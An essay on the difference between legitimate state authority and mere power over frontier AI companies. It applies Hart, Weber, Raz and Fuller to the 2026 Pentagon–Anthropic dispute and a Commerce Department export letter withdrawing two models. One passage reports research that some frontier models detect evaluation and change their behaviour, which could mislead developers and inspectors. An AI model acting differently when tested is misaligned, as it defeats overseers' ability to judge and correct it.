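# Legitimate governance and mere state power over frontier AI companies

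## Power, authority and the means a state has over an AI company

Legitimate governance is control by a state that has the right to exercise it and does so rightfully. Political philosophers have long distinguished it from mere control, which requires only the ability to make people comply. The distinction now matters in practice to companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because governments have started to intervene in which models these companies release and to whom. A government can often make such a company obey, whether or not it has the right to command it.

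Two governments could get the same model withdrawn on the same day by different means. In one country, an agency sends the company a written order that cites a published statute, sets out evidence that the model helps people attack power stations, and allows thirty days to appeal to a court. In the other, a minister phones the chief executive, says the model has to be gone by evening, and mentions in passing that the company is still waiting for a permit for its new data centre. Both companies comply by six o'clock, and their customers see the same error message.

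Suppose also that the danger is real in both countries. Then the telephone call did as much good as the written order, perhaps faster. Something still seems to be missing, mostly in what can happen afterward. The company with the written order can ask a judge whether the statute covers its model, and a rival can read the statute to work out whether its own model is next. After the telephone call, nobody outside the conversation knows which rule the company broke, or whether there was one, and the minister is free to call again about a model that has only embarrassed him.

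### Power, authority and legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the basis of that probability. By this definition, the two governments had equal power over the two companies. Reach is the same idea applied to states and companies. It means a state's practical ability to make a company comply, whether or not the state has the right to.

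Authority adds to power a claim of right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes as a right to issue commands and, possibly, to enforce them by coercion. Since rulers can claim this right without having it, philosophers such as Joseph Raz distinguish de facto authority, which claims the right and which enough people go along with, from legitimate authority, which has the right. An authority passes Raz's own test for legitimacy if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging each matter for themselves. An agency with secret intelligence about how attackers use a model might pass that test with a company that cannot see the intelligence, but an official with a grudge would not.

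The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of control without right. In *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, a gunman threatens to shoot a bank clerk unless he hands over the money, and the clerk complies. Hart argued in a later chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, that the clerk was obliged to pay but had no obligation to. Saying that he was obliged mostly describes his beliefs and motives, which were that he expected serious harm and acted to avoid it. Saying that someone has an obligation applies a rule to him, and it remains true even if he has nothing to fear. For example, a man still has an obligation to report for military service when he is certain that nobody will ever catch him.

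The chief executive who took the telephone call was obliged to withdraw the model. Whether the company also had an obligation depends on whether any rule required it to comply. The minister differs from the gunman because he holds an office and may well have had the authority to order the same withdrawal by letter, though he did not use it. Much informal pressure on companies is mixed in this way, so the gunman is an extreme case and a poor description of most real officials.

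Weber asked why people obey at all. He thought that habit, affection and calculation of advantage all help, but that even together they are an unreliable basis for rule. Rulers normally also need their subjects, and above all their own staff, to believe that the rulers are entitled to rule. Weber classified systems of authority by the basis of that belief. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of old custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Legal authority rests on belief in the legality of rules and in the right of office-holders to give commands under them, and people owe an office-holder obedience only within the scope of the office. Weber did not count market power as authority. A bank big enough to force other banks into a cartel has influence over them, but it has authority only if it can give them orders that they obey because they are orders. Likewise,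 a government that is merely an AI company's largest customer has influence over the company but not authority.

Weber described sociological legitimacy, which is people's belief that a government has the right to rule. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) separates the question of why people put up with others' power over them from the question of whether they should, and answering the first does not by itself answer the second. People can be mistaken in believing that a government has the right to rule, which would be impossible if the right consisted only of that belief. Weber also observed that every system of authority tries to cultivate the belief. Obedience is poor evidence even that people hold it, since, as he noted, they may fake loyalty for gain or submit because they see no acceptable alternative. A company that thanks a minister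 in a press release may be doing so for either reason.

Belief in a state's legitimacy still matters. A defender of Weber can say that a state whose subjects accept its claim needs less violence to keep the peace, which is a moral good. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took a middle position. He held that people's belief in a power's legitimacy is not enough to make it legitimate, and that it is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". But an order against an unpopular company can have wide approval and no basis in law, so a judge or the company cannot determine from public approval whether the government had the right to give it.

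Whether a decision is legitimate is also a separate question from whether it is right on the merits. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. By the same reasoning, an agency with the authority to withdraw a model may withdraw a harmless one, and a minister who lacks that authority may target a model that should be withdrawn.

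### The means of control

A state's reach over an AI company consists of particular means, and a state that lacks one can often use another. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists many of the means states use to constrain AI companies, including fines, antitrust law, compulsory audits, export controls and the denial of electricity, cloud services and computing power. It helps to ask how each one constrains the company and whether it leaves a formal written decision that a court, a parliament or a journalist could later examine.

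With a statute backed by fines, the legislature sets a duty in advance and makes it expensive for a company to break it. Of all the means a state has, this leaves the fullest record, because the law is public and each fine requires a decision specifying the breach.

A licence requirement constrains a company earlier, because the company may not act until an agency permits it. A long delay can have the same effect as a refusal for a company whose model will be out of date in six months, but unlike a refusal, it is usually not a formal decision.

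Export controls are a kind of licensing that covers what leaves the country and, in American law, some transfers to foreigners inside it. The rules are usually public, but the US Commerce Department can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter is a formal decision, but the government does not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The department had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China before June 2026, when it sent one to the AI developer Anthropic covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

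As a customer, a government can pressure an AI company by threatening its revenue. It can write conditions into its contracts, decline to renew them, or go further and designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all federal work. The Department of War (the Pentagon) applied one to Anthropic in February 2026. An official who quietly buys from someone else may leave very little record, whereas a designation requires a formal decision.

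An investigation can hurt a company long before anyone finds a breach, because the company has to hand over documents, pay lawyers and explain itself to investors. The demand for documents is formal, but the inquiry may run for years and end without a decision the company could contest.

Compulsory-production powers let a state make a company do something, rather than stop it from acting. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, the President can require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before other customers' orders. The President's order is formal and cites its legal basis.

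With an ownership stake, the state controls the company from inside, through votes, board seats or a veto over certain decisions. The purchase leaves a contract, but the state's later actions as a shareholder appear only in the company's minutes, if anywhere, and look like business decisions.

The last means is informal pressure, which is influence by threat, request or bargain without a formal legal order. American lawyers call the verbal kind jawboning. Informal pressure works because the state can fall back on its other means, as it could with the data-centre permit when the minister called. It may leave no record except what the people on the call remember.

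Singh and Reuel also list ways a company can resist a state: it can refuse an order, lobby, threaten to relocate, or keep officials from inspecting how its model works. A state that depends on a company's products or jobs may have less reach in practice than its laws give it.

### The American legal vocabulary

Congress, the elected legislature, makes federal statutes. Executive agencies such as the Commerce Department carry them out under the President's direction, and an agency has only the powers that some law gives it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes three layers of export control: a statute, the Export Control Reform Act; regulations that a Commerce Department bureau administers under it; and perhaps a letter to a single company. The regulations or the letter can fail if the layer above does not support them.

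The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the general rules for federal agencies. For most new regulations, they must publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result. A company harmed by an agency's final action can usually sue, and a court will set the action aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. A telephone call from an agency seldom counts as final action. Congress has also exempted some areas from the Act, including most of export control.

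Two constitutional guarantees apply even where the APA does not. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause forbids the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which at its core means notice and a chance to respond before an impartial decision-maker. Companies can invoke it. The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, whether by censoring a company beforehand or by punishing it for what it says in public. How far the amendment protects an AI model's code or output is much less settled, though the Harvard Law Review notes that the export regulations already exempt widely disseminated software, an exception it traces to First Amendment values.

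### Whether law is only organised force

A sceptic will reply that a state with authority is only a better-organised gunman. The view is an old one. Thomas Hobbes held that a ruler whom people obey under threat is as legitimate as one they have set up by agreement, provided that he protects them. The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin defined law as the general commands of a sovereign, backed by threats. By a sovereign he meant a person or body that most people habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody. On this account the written order and the telephone call are both threats and differ only in form. The court that hears an appeal against the written order belongs to the same state that issued it. Whichever order the company receives, its lawyers will want to know what happens if it refuses.

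Hart (1958) answered in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, "Law surely is not the gunman situation writ large." His main argument was that the sceptic cannot explain where the lawmaker comes from. When the members of a legislature change, nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the new ones, yet their first statute is law because they followed an accepted procedure. Without that procedure, nothing they do makes law. A legal system therefore has primary rules, which impose duties, and secondary rules for identifying the primary ones, changing them and settling disputes over them. The written order is subject to these secondary rules, so a judge can find that the agency never had the power it used and that the order was unlawful, even though the company obeyed it. The telephone call was never presented as law, so it can fail to work but cannot be invalid in this way.

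Hart also argued against the idea that having an obligation means being likely to suffer for disobedience. On that view, it would be a contradiction to say that a man who has bribed the court still has an obligation, but it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* adds the case of the highest courts, which have a duty to apply the law even though no sanction enforces that duty. Hart compared someone who holds this view to an observer who watches a traffic signal and learns only that cars tend to stop on red, not that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

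In *Laws and Morals*, Hart argued that a government's coercive power itself depends on acceptance. Unlike a gunman, who needs only a gun, a minister needs officials who will carry out his orders, and a state has little or no machinery of coercion unless enough people cooperate with its rules voluntarily.

Hart acknowledged that this proves little. People may accept a legal system out of self-interest or habit, or because everyone else does, and a system that officials accept may still oppress part of the population, who have only reasons to fear it. Some legal philosophers think that his arguments fail and that force belongs in the definition of law. Even if they are right, the sceptic is right only about the word "law", and the company with the written order still has a published rule, a set of reasons and an appeal that the other company lacks. But Hart's reply makes only part of the case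 for legitimate governance. It separates legal authority from force, but an order can have legal authority even if no government had the right to give it.

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed further tests, and six of them matter most for AI companies:

- A mandate to rule: the people in government hold office through a process, usually election, that entitles them to govern.
- Legality: officials use power under public, general rules that someone entitled to make them made in advance.
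- Proper purpose: officials use a power for the end for which they received it, and do not hide another end behind a pretext.
- Reviewability: an independent body can examine the decision and undo it.
- Accountability: those who decide must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.
- Public justification: the government gives reasons that those subject to its power could examine and accept.

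## Whether being elected gives a government the right to direct AI companies

Much of the public argument about AI companies in early 2026 was about who had a mandate. It began with a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Tuesday and gave him until Friday to agree. Amodei refused, and on Friday 27 February Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

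OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. The next night its chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on X. He wrote that there was more debate than he had expected about whether power should lie with "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" (quoted in The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*). Altman preferred the government. At an investors' conference the following week, he said that companies undermine democracy when they resist the government because "some people don't like the person or people currently in charge", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It's Bad For Society'* (2026).

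Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had already made a similar case. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said it was "not democratic" for one company to add policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Hegseth was more blunt in the post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, writing that the Commander-in-Chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

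Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Decisions with wide public effects should be in the hands of people whom the public can remove.
2. Frontier AI companies make such decisions, and the public cannot remove the people who run them.
3. The public can remove elected officials.
4. So elected officials may direct the companies.

Altman, the argument's best-known advocate, never wrote it out this way, and he does not think that winning an election lets a government direct a company to do anything it chooses. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he promised OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", and that he called the government's fight with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

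### Why a majority has authority

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues for majority voting from the fact that people who disagree must still live under one policy. For example, people will go on disagreeing about how far the state should use AI to watch its citizens, however long they argue. Waldron defends majority voting because it lets people act together without pretending to agree, and because it gives each person's view as much weight as it can have while counting everyone's equally.

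Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, grounds democratic authority in public equality. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises this as the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise as equal treatment. Christiano argues, roughly, that everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience, so nobody can show the others that his judgment deserves extra weight. Only an equal say for each person is therefore fair in a way everybody can see. Someone who defies the result because he is sure it is wrong puts his own judgment above everyone else's on a matter that concerns them as much as him.

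Suppose Congress passed a law letting the military search commercial location data with AI under a judge's supervision. An executive who secretly trained his company's model to botch those searches would be putting his own judgment above that of the whole electorate. Even if he understood AI far better than the voters do, that would not by itself give him the right to rule them. David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring a right to rule from greater knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

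Christiano's argument also limits the authority of majorities. A majority that passed a law taking the vote or free speech from a minority would destroy the equality on which its authority rests, and nobody would have a duty to obey that law. An AI company could try to argue that mass surveillance crosses the same limit. It would have a decent case against a programme for watching the government's opponents, but a much weaker one against a law that let police scan public websites for threats.

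### Whether AI companies rule anyone

A decision does not belong to elected officials just because it affects many people. A publisher's choice of books can change how a country thinks, and few people want ministers to choose the books. Voters cannot remove central bankers or constitutional judges, though those bodies answer to elected people indirectly, since legislators can change a central bank's mandate and, as Rost notes, occasionally do. A narrower principle is more plausible. If someone makes rules that other people have to live under, the public should be able to change the rules or replace the people who make them, at least through its representatives.

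The legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI companies do make rules of that kind. AI systems already rank what people read and filter job applicants, and frontier developers write the "constitutions" and other limits that determine what their models output to users around the world. Some technology companies have tried to earn acceptance by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court would. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company holding so much power over public debate. To justify that power, he argues, the rules need an author that the public recognises as its own.

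Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, so his argument mainly predicts that people will not accept company rule. A related normative objection is that private power can affect people who have no control over it. A company's defender can reply that customers may leave and that shareholders may replace the board. Neither option is available to a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system, who may never learn which company made the model.

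Some critics conclude that the state should own the technology. In his column *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national-security journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for expropriating the AI companies, which he regards as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. The Strategist's commentary is milder, but it finds even an oligopoly over advanced AI an unacceptable concentration of power, and holds that a democratic state has a legitimacy a company cannot have. It also quotes Altman's view that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence "were a government project".

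If these critics are correct, the companies have no right to the power they hold, but it does not follow that a particular official has a right to it. Nationalisation also leaves open which officials would run the companies, and that should matter a great deal to anyone who shares Ackerman's worry about the security state.

The Pentagon dispute was an odd example of company rule, because Anthropic was setting terms of sale for one customer. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence contractor Anduril, objected even to this. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a defence company that goes beyond what elected leaders say about whom it works with wants a "corporatocracy". Anthropic says it "understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions" and that it had never objected to particular operations. Amodei also said it was the Department's prerogative to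 pick contractors that suit it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, sees merit in both the government's position and the company's, and writes that neither side "gets to conscript the other". He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly, but that a company may choose its customers and its terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere.

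Whether Anthropic's terms amounted to a veto depends on how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers. It also had contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI reached its new deal the same day. But US Central Command kept using Claude during air strikes on Iran hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Department Of War Blacklisting Anthropic Sets 'Extremely Scary Precedent'*. Switching evidently takes time, which is a reason to sign contracts with several suppliers and perhaps to legislate about continuity of supply, but it does not make a seller's refusal a law that binds the public.

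### What an election hands over

Voters did not elect Hegseth or Michael. Altman, quoted in TechRadar's *'Find a way to work together'*, allows for this when he says that the decisions belong to a "democratically elected process" and to the people appointed through it. Most governments work this way. Voters choose a president, who picks a secretary and can dismiss him. But voters have less control than the phrase "elected officials" suggests. Trump is in his second term and the Constitution bars him from a third, so they can no longer vote him out. They can still punish his party or elect a Congress willing to impeach him.

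AI models affect many people who cannot vote for the government directing the companies that make them. Gizmodo's objection is in its headline, *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* If a German hospital loses access to an American model, its staff and patients have no vote in American elections. Altman's argument would also give China's government no right to direct its AI companies, because China's national leaders do not face competitive elections.

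There is a larger gap between holding an office and having the right to give a particular order, because an election decides only who holds the office. The constitution and statutes determine what the holder may do. A mayor who wins 80 percent of the vote still cannot order a bakery to stop selling bread to her opponent. Voters also don't choose policies one at a time. A vote for a president because of inflation doesn't express a view on autonomous weapons. Senator Chris Coons claimed in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) that "vast majorities of Americans" supported Anthropic's two limits. If he was right, the public disagreed on this issue with the president it had elected.

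Coons holds elected office too, as do Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to put industry at the service of national security, not to give the President and his defence secretary "tools to extort American companies". Politicians of either party can say this when the other holds the presidency, and a senator's statement isn't binding. Still, when elected people disagree, the principle that they should decide doesn't settle the matter unless we know which of them has the power to decide, and how.

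Waldron's and Christiano's arguments fit legislatures best. Hundreds of representatives from rival parties argue in public and then vote, and the losers can see that their side was heard. A defence secretary who sets terms in a meeting with one chief executive does not settle public disagreement in this way. He can act with the legislature's authority if he acts under a statute. Michael's own description of how rules come about implies that the Pentagon needed such a statute, but in the remarks Breaking Defense reported, he named no law requiring a supplier to accept every lawful use.

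Michael's stronger argument is that the country already has surveillance laws and rules on autonomous weapons, made by the people entitled to make them, and a company that adds its own limits is second-guessing them. Rozenshtein replies that the surveillance laws predate AI that can monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers more than the legislators had in mind. He also points out that Congress has set no substantive rules about which military uses of AI are acceptable. He wants Congress to write them, partly because a company's limits last only until the government changes supplier. Castro (2026) makes the same appeal in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*.

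A president's defender will say that Congress is slow and may never act, and that the President and vice-president are the only officials the whole country elects. The Constitution also gives the President command of the armed forces, which Trump relied on when he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", in a post quoted by Common Dreams. This is a good argument for military operations. But Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Selling Anthropic computing time for its civilian customers does not involve commanding troops, so the authority to ban a cloud provider from doing so would have to come from somewhere else.

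### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority gives elections no special role. He called it the service conception because he thought authorities exist to help the people they direct do what those people already have reason to do. An AI developer, for example, has reason not to sell a model that helps people make biological weapons, whether or not any law forbids it.

Raz's test, which he called the normal justification thesis in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is whether people act better on their own reasons if they obey. When an authority passes this test, its directive replaces people's own weighing of the reasons it covers. Raz compared this to arbitration. Two companies that take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if each treats the ruling as just another consideration and then decides for itself.

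Suppose a regulator that knows less about a model than its developer does orders the developer to install a filter. The developer's engineers know from their own tests that the filter will block chemistry students and let determined attackers through. The company would do worse by obeying, so on Raz's test this order has no authority over it. Raz accepted results of this kind. He wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even though most people are.

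This only partly supports developers, because the test concerns how well someone acts, and knowledge is only part of that. A company that will lose its biggest customer if it delays a release has a strong motive to read its safety tests generously. A regulator with no revenue at stake could make a better decision about whether to wait, even with less information. Developers' knowledge is also limited. According to research cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), some frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, with accuracy approaching 80 percent, and adjust their behaviour. Such a model could mislead the company that built it as well as an outside inspector.

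The regulator's position is much stronger when it sees risks that no single developer sees. For example, five developers might each notice a few odd requests about the same brand of water-treatment controller, block a couple of accounts, and move on. A regulator that receives all five reports can see that one group is spreading its work across five models. An order to block that group would help every developer do what it already has reason to do. The regulator may be unable to show any developer its rivals' data, but this need not defeat its authority, because Raz's test requires only that developers can judge its record over time, not that they follow its reasoning.

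The same regulator can also solve a coordination problem. Each developer might be glad to hold back a risky feature for two months if the others did, but would lose customers by waiting alone. If the regulator sets one date for everybody, each developer can wait without losing customers to the others. All this assumes that the regulator receives the reports. Rost found no effective system for reporting AI incidents in the UK, while California's SB 53 requires reports for frontier models.

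On Raz's account, an agency can have authority over incident reports and release dates but not over the design of filters, and its authority may differ from one company to the next. This conflicts with governments' claim to authority over everyone in their territory. It also makes the law harder to administer, since every company will be tempted to decide that, like Raz's expert pharmacologist, it knows enough to be exempt.

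Estlund's point about experts and bosses is also an objection to Raz. You would play better chess if you obeyed a grandmaster, but she would still have no right to order you to move your bishop. Raz can partly answer that bad chess harms only the player, while a developer's reasons for caution are mostly duties to other people. That explains why somebody should be able to stop the developer, but not who. On the democratic argument, a legislature chosen by equal votes can decide who the regulator is, and Raz's test is then a good guide to which decisions the legislature should hand over to the regulator.

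### How existing arrangements score

In 2026 Tony Rost, who directs a research institute on the governance of advanced AI, published two papers that use the same checklist of six tests drawn from political theory. Legitimacy requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Accountability requires a forum that can obtain information, demand justification and impose consequences. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt the AI system. Non-domination requires that affected people can effectively contest decisions. Subsidiarity places authority at the lowest level where it works, and resilience is the capacity to survive the failure of one part.

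*Cognitive Comparability* applies the tests to an imagined superintelligent AI with a limited role in government, which fails four of them for reasons that better engineering would not fix. The trouble, Rost argues, is that people cannot hold an authority to account, or contest its decisions, once they can no longer judge its performance for themselves. *From Disclosure* turns to six arrangements, five that govern AI and one, the nuclear inspection regime, that people often propose as a model for it:

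| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
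| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The voluntary commitments do worst, failing four tests, which supports the complaint that AI companies answer only to themselves. Rost rates the EU AI Act's legitimacy as strained, even though he considers it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world because it went through the European Parliament after wide consultation. The Act puts the same facial-recognition technology in different risk classes depending on its use, without explaining the difference in terms that affected people can follow. It also leaves unelected standards bodies to turn words such as "fairness" into technical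 specifications. The US Food and Drug Administration, whose officials are also unelected, scores higher because it reviews devices on evidence that any qualified person can check, under a mandate from Congress.

Rost alone assigned these ratings, using tests he designed. He offers the patterns as hypotheses, left China out because he could not read the regulations in Chinese, and concedes that another analyst might rate borderline cases differently. His legitimacy test also gives heavy weight to public reasons, so a law passed by fully elected lawmakers can still be rated lower if they explain it badly. Someone who thinks, as Waldron does, that legitimacy comes mostly from the vote would rate the AI Act higher. Rost also did not rate anything like Hegseth's ultimatum, which was a single demand on a single company.

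Elected officials have a claim to power that no AI company has, because people with equal votes chose them and can peacefully replace them at the next election. Altman is therefore right that a company should not pick and choose among presidents. Rozenshtein imagines a new president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it refuses to support asylum processing. Having won the election, she could decline to renew its contracts, whatever Musk thought of her. But to forbid every military contractor to do business with xAI, she would need a statute that allowed it.

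## Legal authority: general rules and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

What an elected government may do also depends on legality, which concerns the form of the rules its officials act under and who made those rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable AI models offline with a letter to one company, and lawyers disagreed about whether any law allowed it.

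### The form of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explains what form law needs through the story of Rex, a well-meaning king who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails. Rex first decides each dispute as it comes, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. When his subjects object, he offers to announce the rules after he has applied them. Later versions of the code are unintelligible, contradict themselves, demand the impossible and change daily. He finally gets the code right, but his judgments bear no relation to it.

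Turned around, Rex's failures give eight requirements for law:

1. General: rules exist, rather than a string of one-off decisions.
2. Public: the people who must follow the rules can read them.
3. Prospective: the rules govern what people do later, not what they have already done.
4. Clear: people can tell what the rules require.
5. Consistent: no rule demands what another forbids.
6. Possible to obey: people are able to do what the rules require.
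7. Stable: the rules do not change so often that people cannot plan by them.
8. Applied as written: officials act on the rules they have announced.

Fuller thought that a system which fails completely on any one of these is not a legal system. Partial failures are a matter of degree, and every real system has some. He saw legality as a kind of bargain. A government that publishes a rule in effect promises to judge people by it, and people who keep the rule can expect the government to leave them alone. An AI developer that spends months training a model relies heavily on that promise, as do the customers who build products on the model.

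An official who must act on published rules will sometimes have to leave a danger alone because nobody thought to write a rule about it.

### Who may make the rule

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on a president acting without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorised this. Truman relied on his constitutional powers, and the Court ruled against him six to three.

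Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which lawyers now cite more than the Court's own. He sorted presidential actions into three groups according to Congress's position. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, because he then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in a "zone of twilight", where whether his action is lawful may depend more on events than on legal theory. If he acts against Congress's will, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and his action is lawful only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away. Jackson put Truman in the third group because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman had not followed them.

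Officials normally cite a statute as authority for their actions, so the dispute is about how much the statute covers. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress, not merely a possible reading of the text. Judges who favour the doctrine think Congress is unlikely to grant such a large power in vague language. Critics reply that Congress often chooses broad words on purpose, because it cannot foresee new problems, and that the doctrine lets judges take back powers Congress meant to give.

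The Supreme Court came back to this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Court held that the law gives the President no authority to impose them (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

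Six justices joined that holding, but only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined the part of the opinion that rejected the tariffs on the statute's text. Roberts also rejected the administration's argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs. He suggested that courts should be sceptical when a government relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reported. A company challenging an AI order therefore has three justices' support for demanding clear authorisation, but would need a good textual argument to win over the other three.

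### The order of 12 June

Under the administration's policy at the start of June 2026, AI developers did not need permission to release a model. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

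Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to break into computer systems. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release.

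Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that a 24-hour scramble followed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

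Until further notice, the company had to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg reported this wording on 16 June from a copy of the letter, and NewsTimes reprinted the story as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

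David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, with results serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and, by his account, used export controls only after Anthropic refused.

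Anthropic says the weakness was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including some from other companies, found the same software flaws. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. But other people could also try the models it used, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that anyone could check.

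On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority, evidence and standards (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

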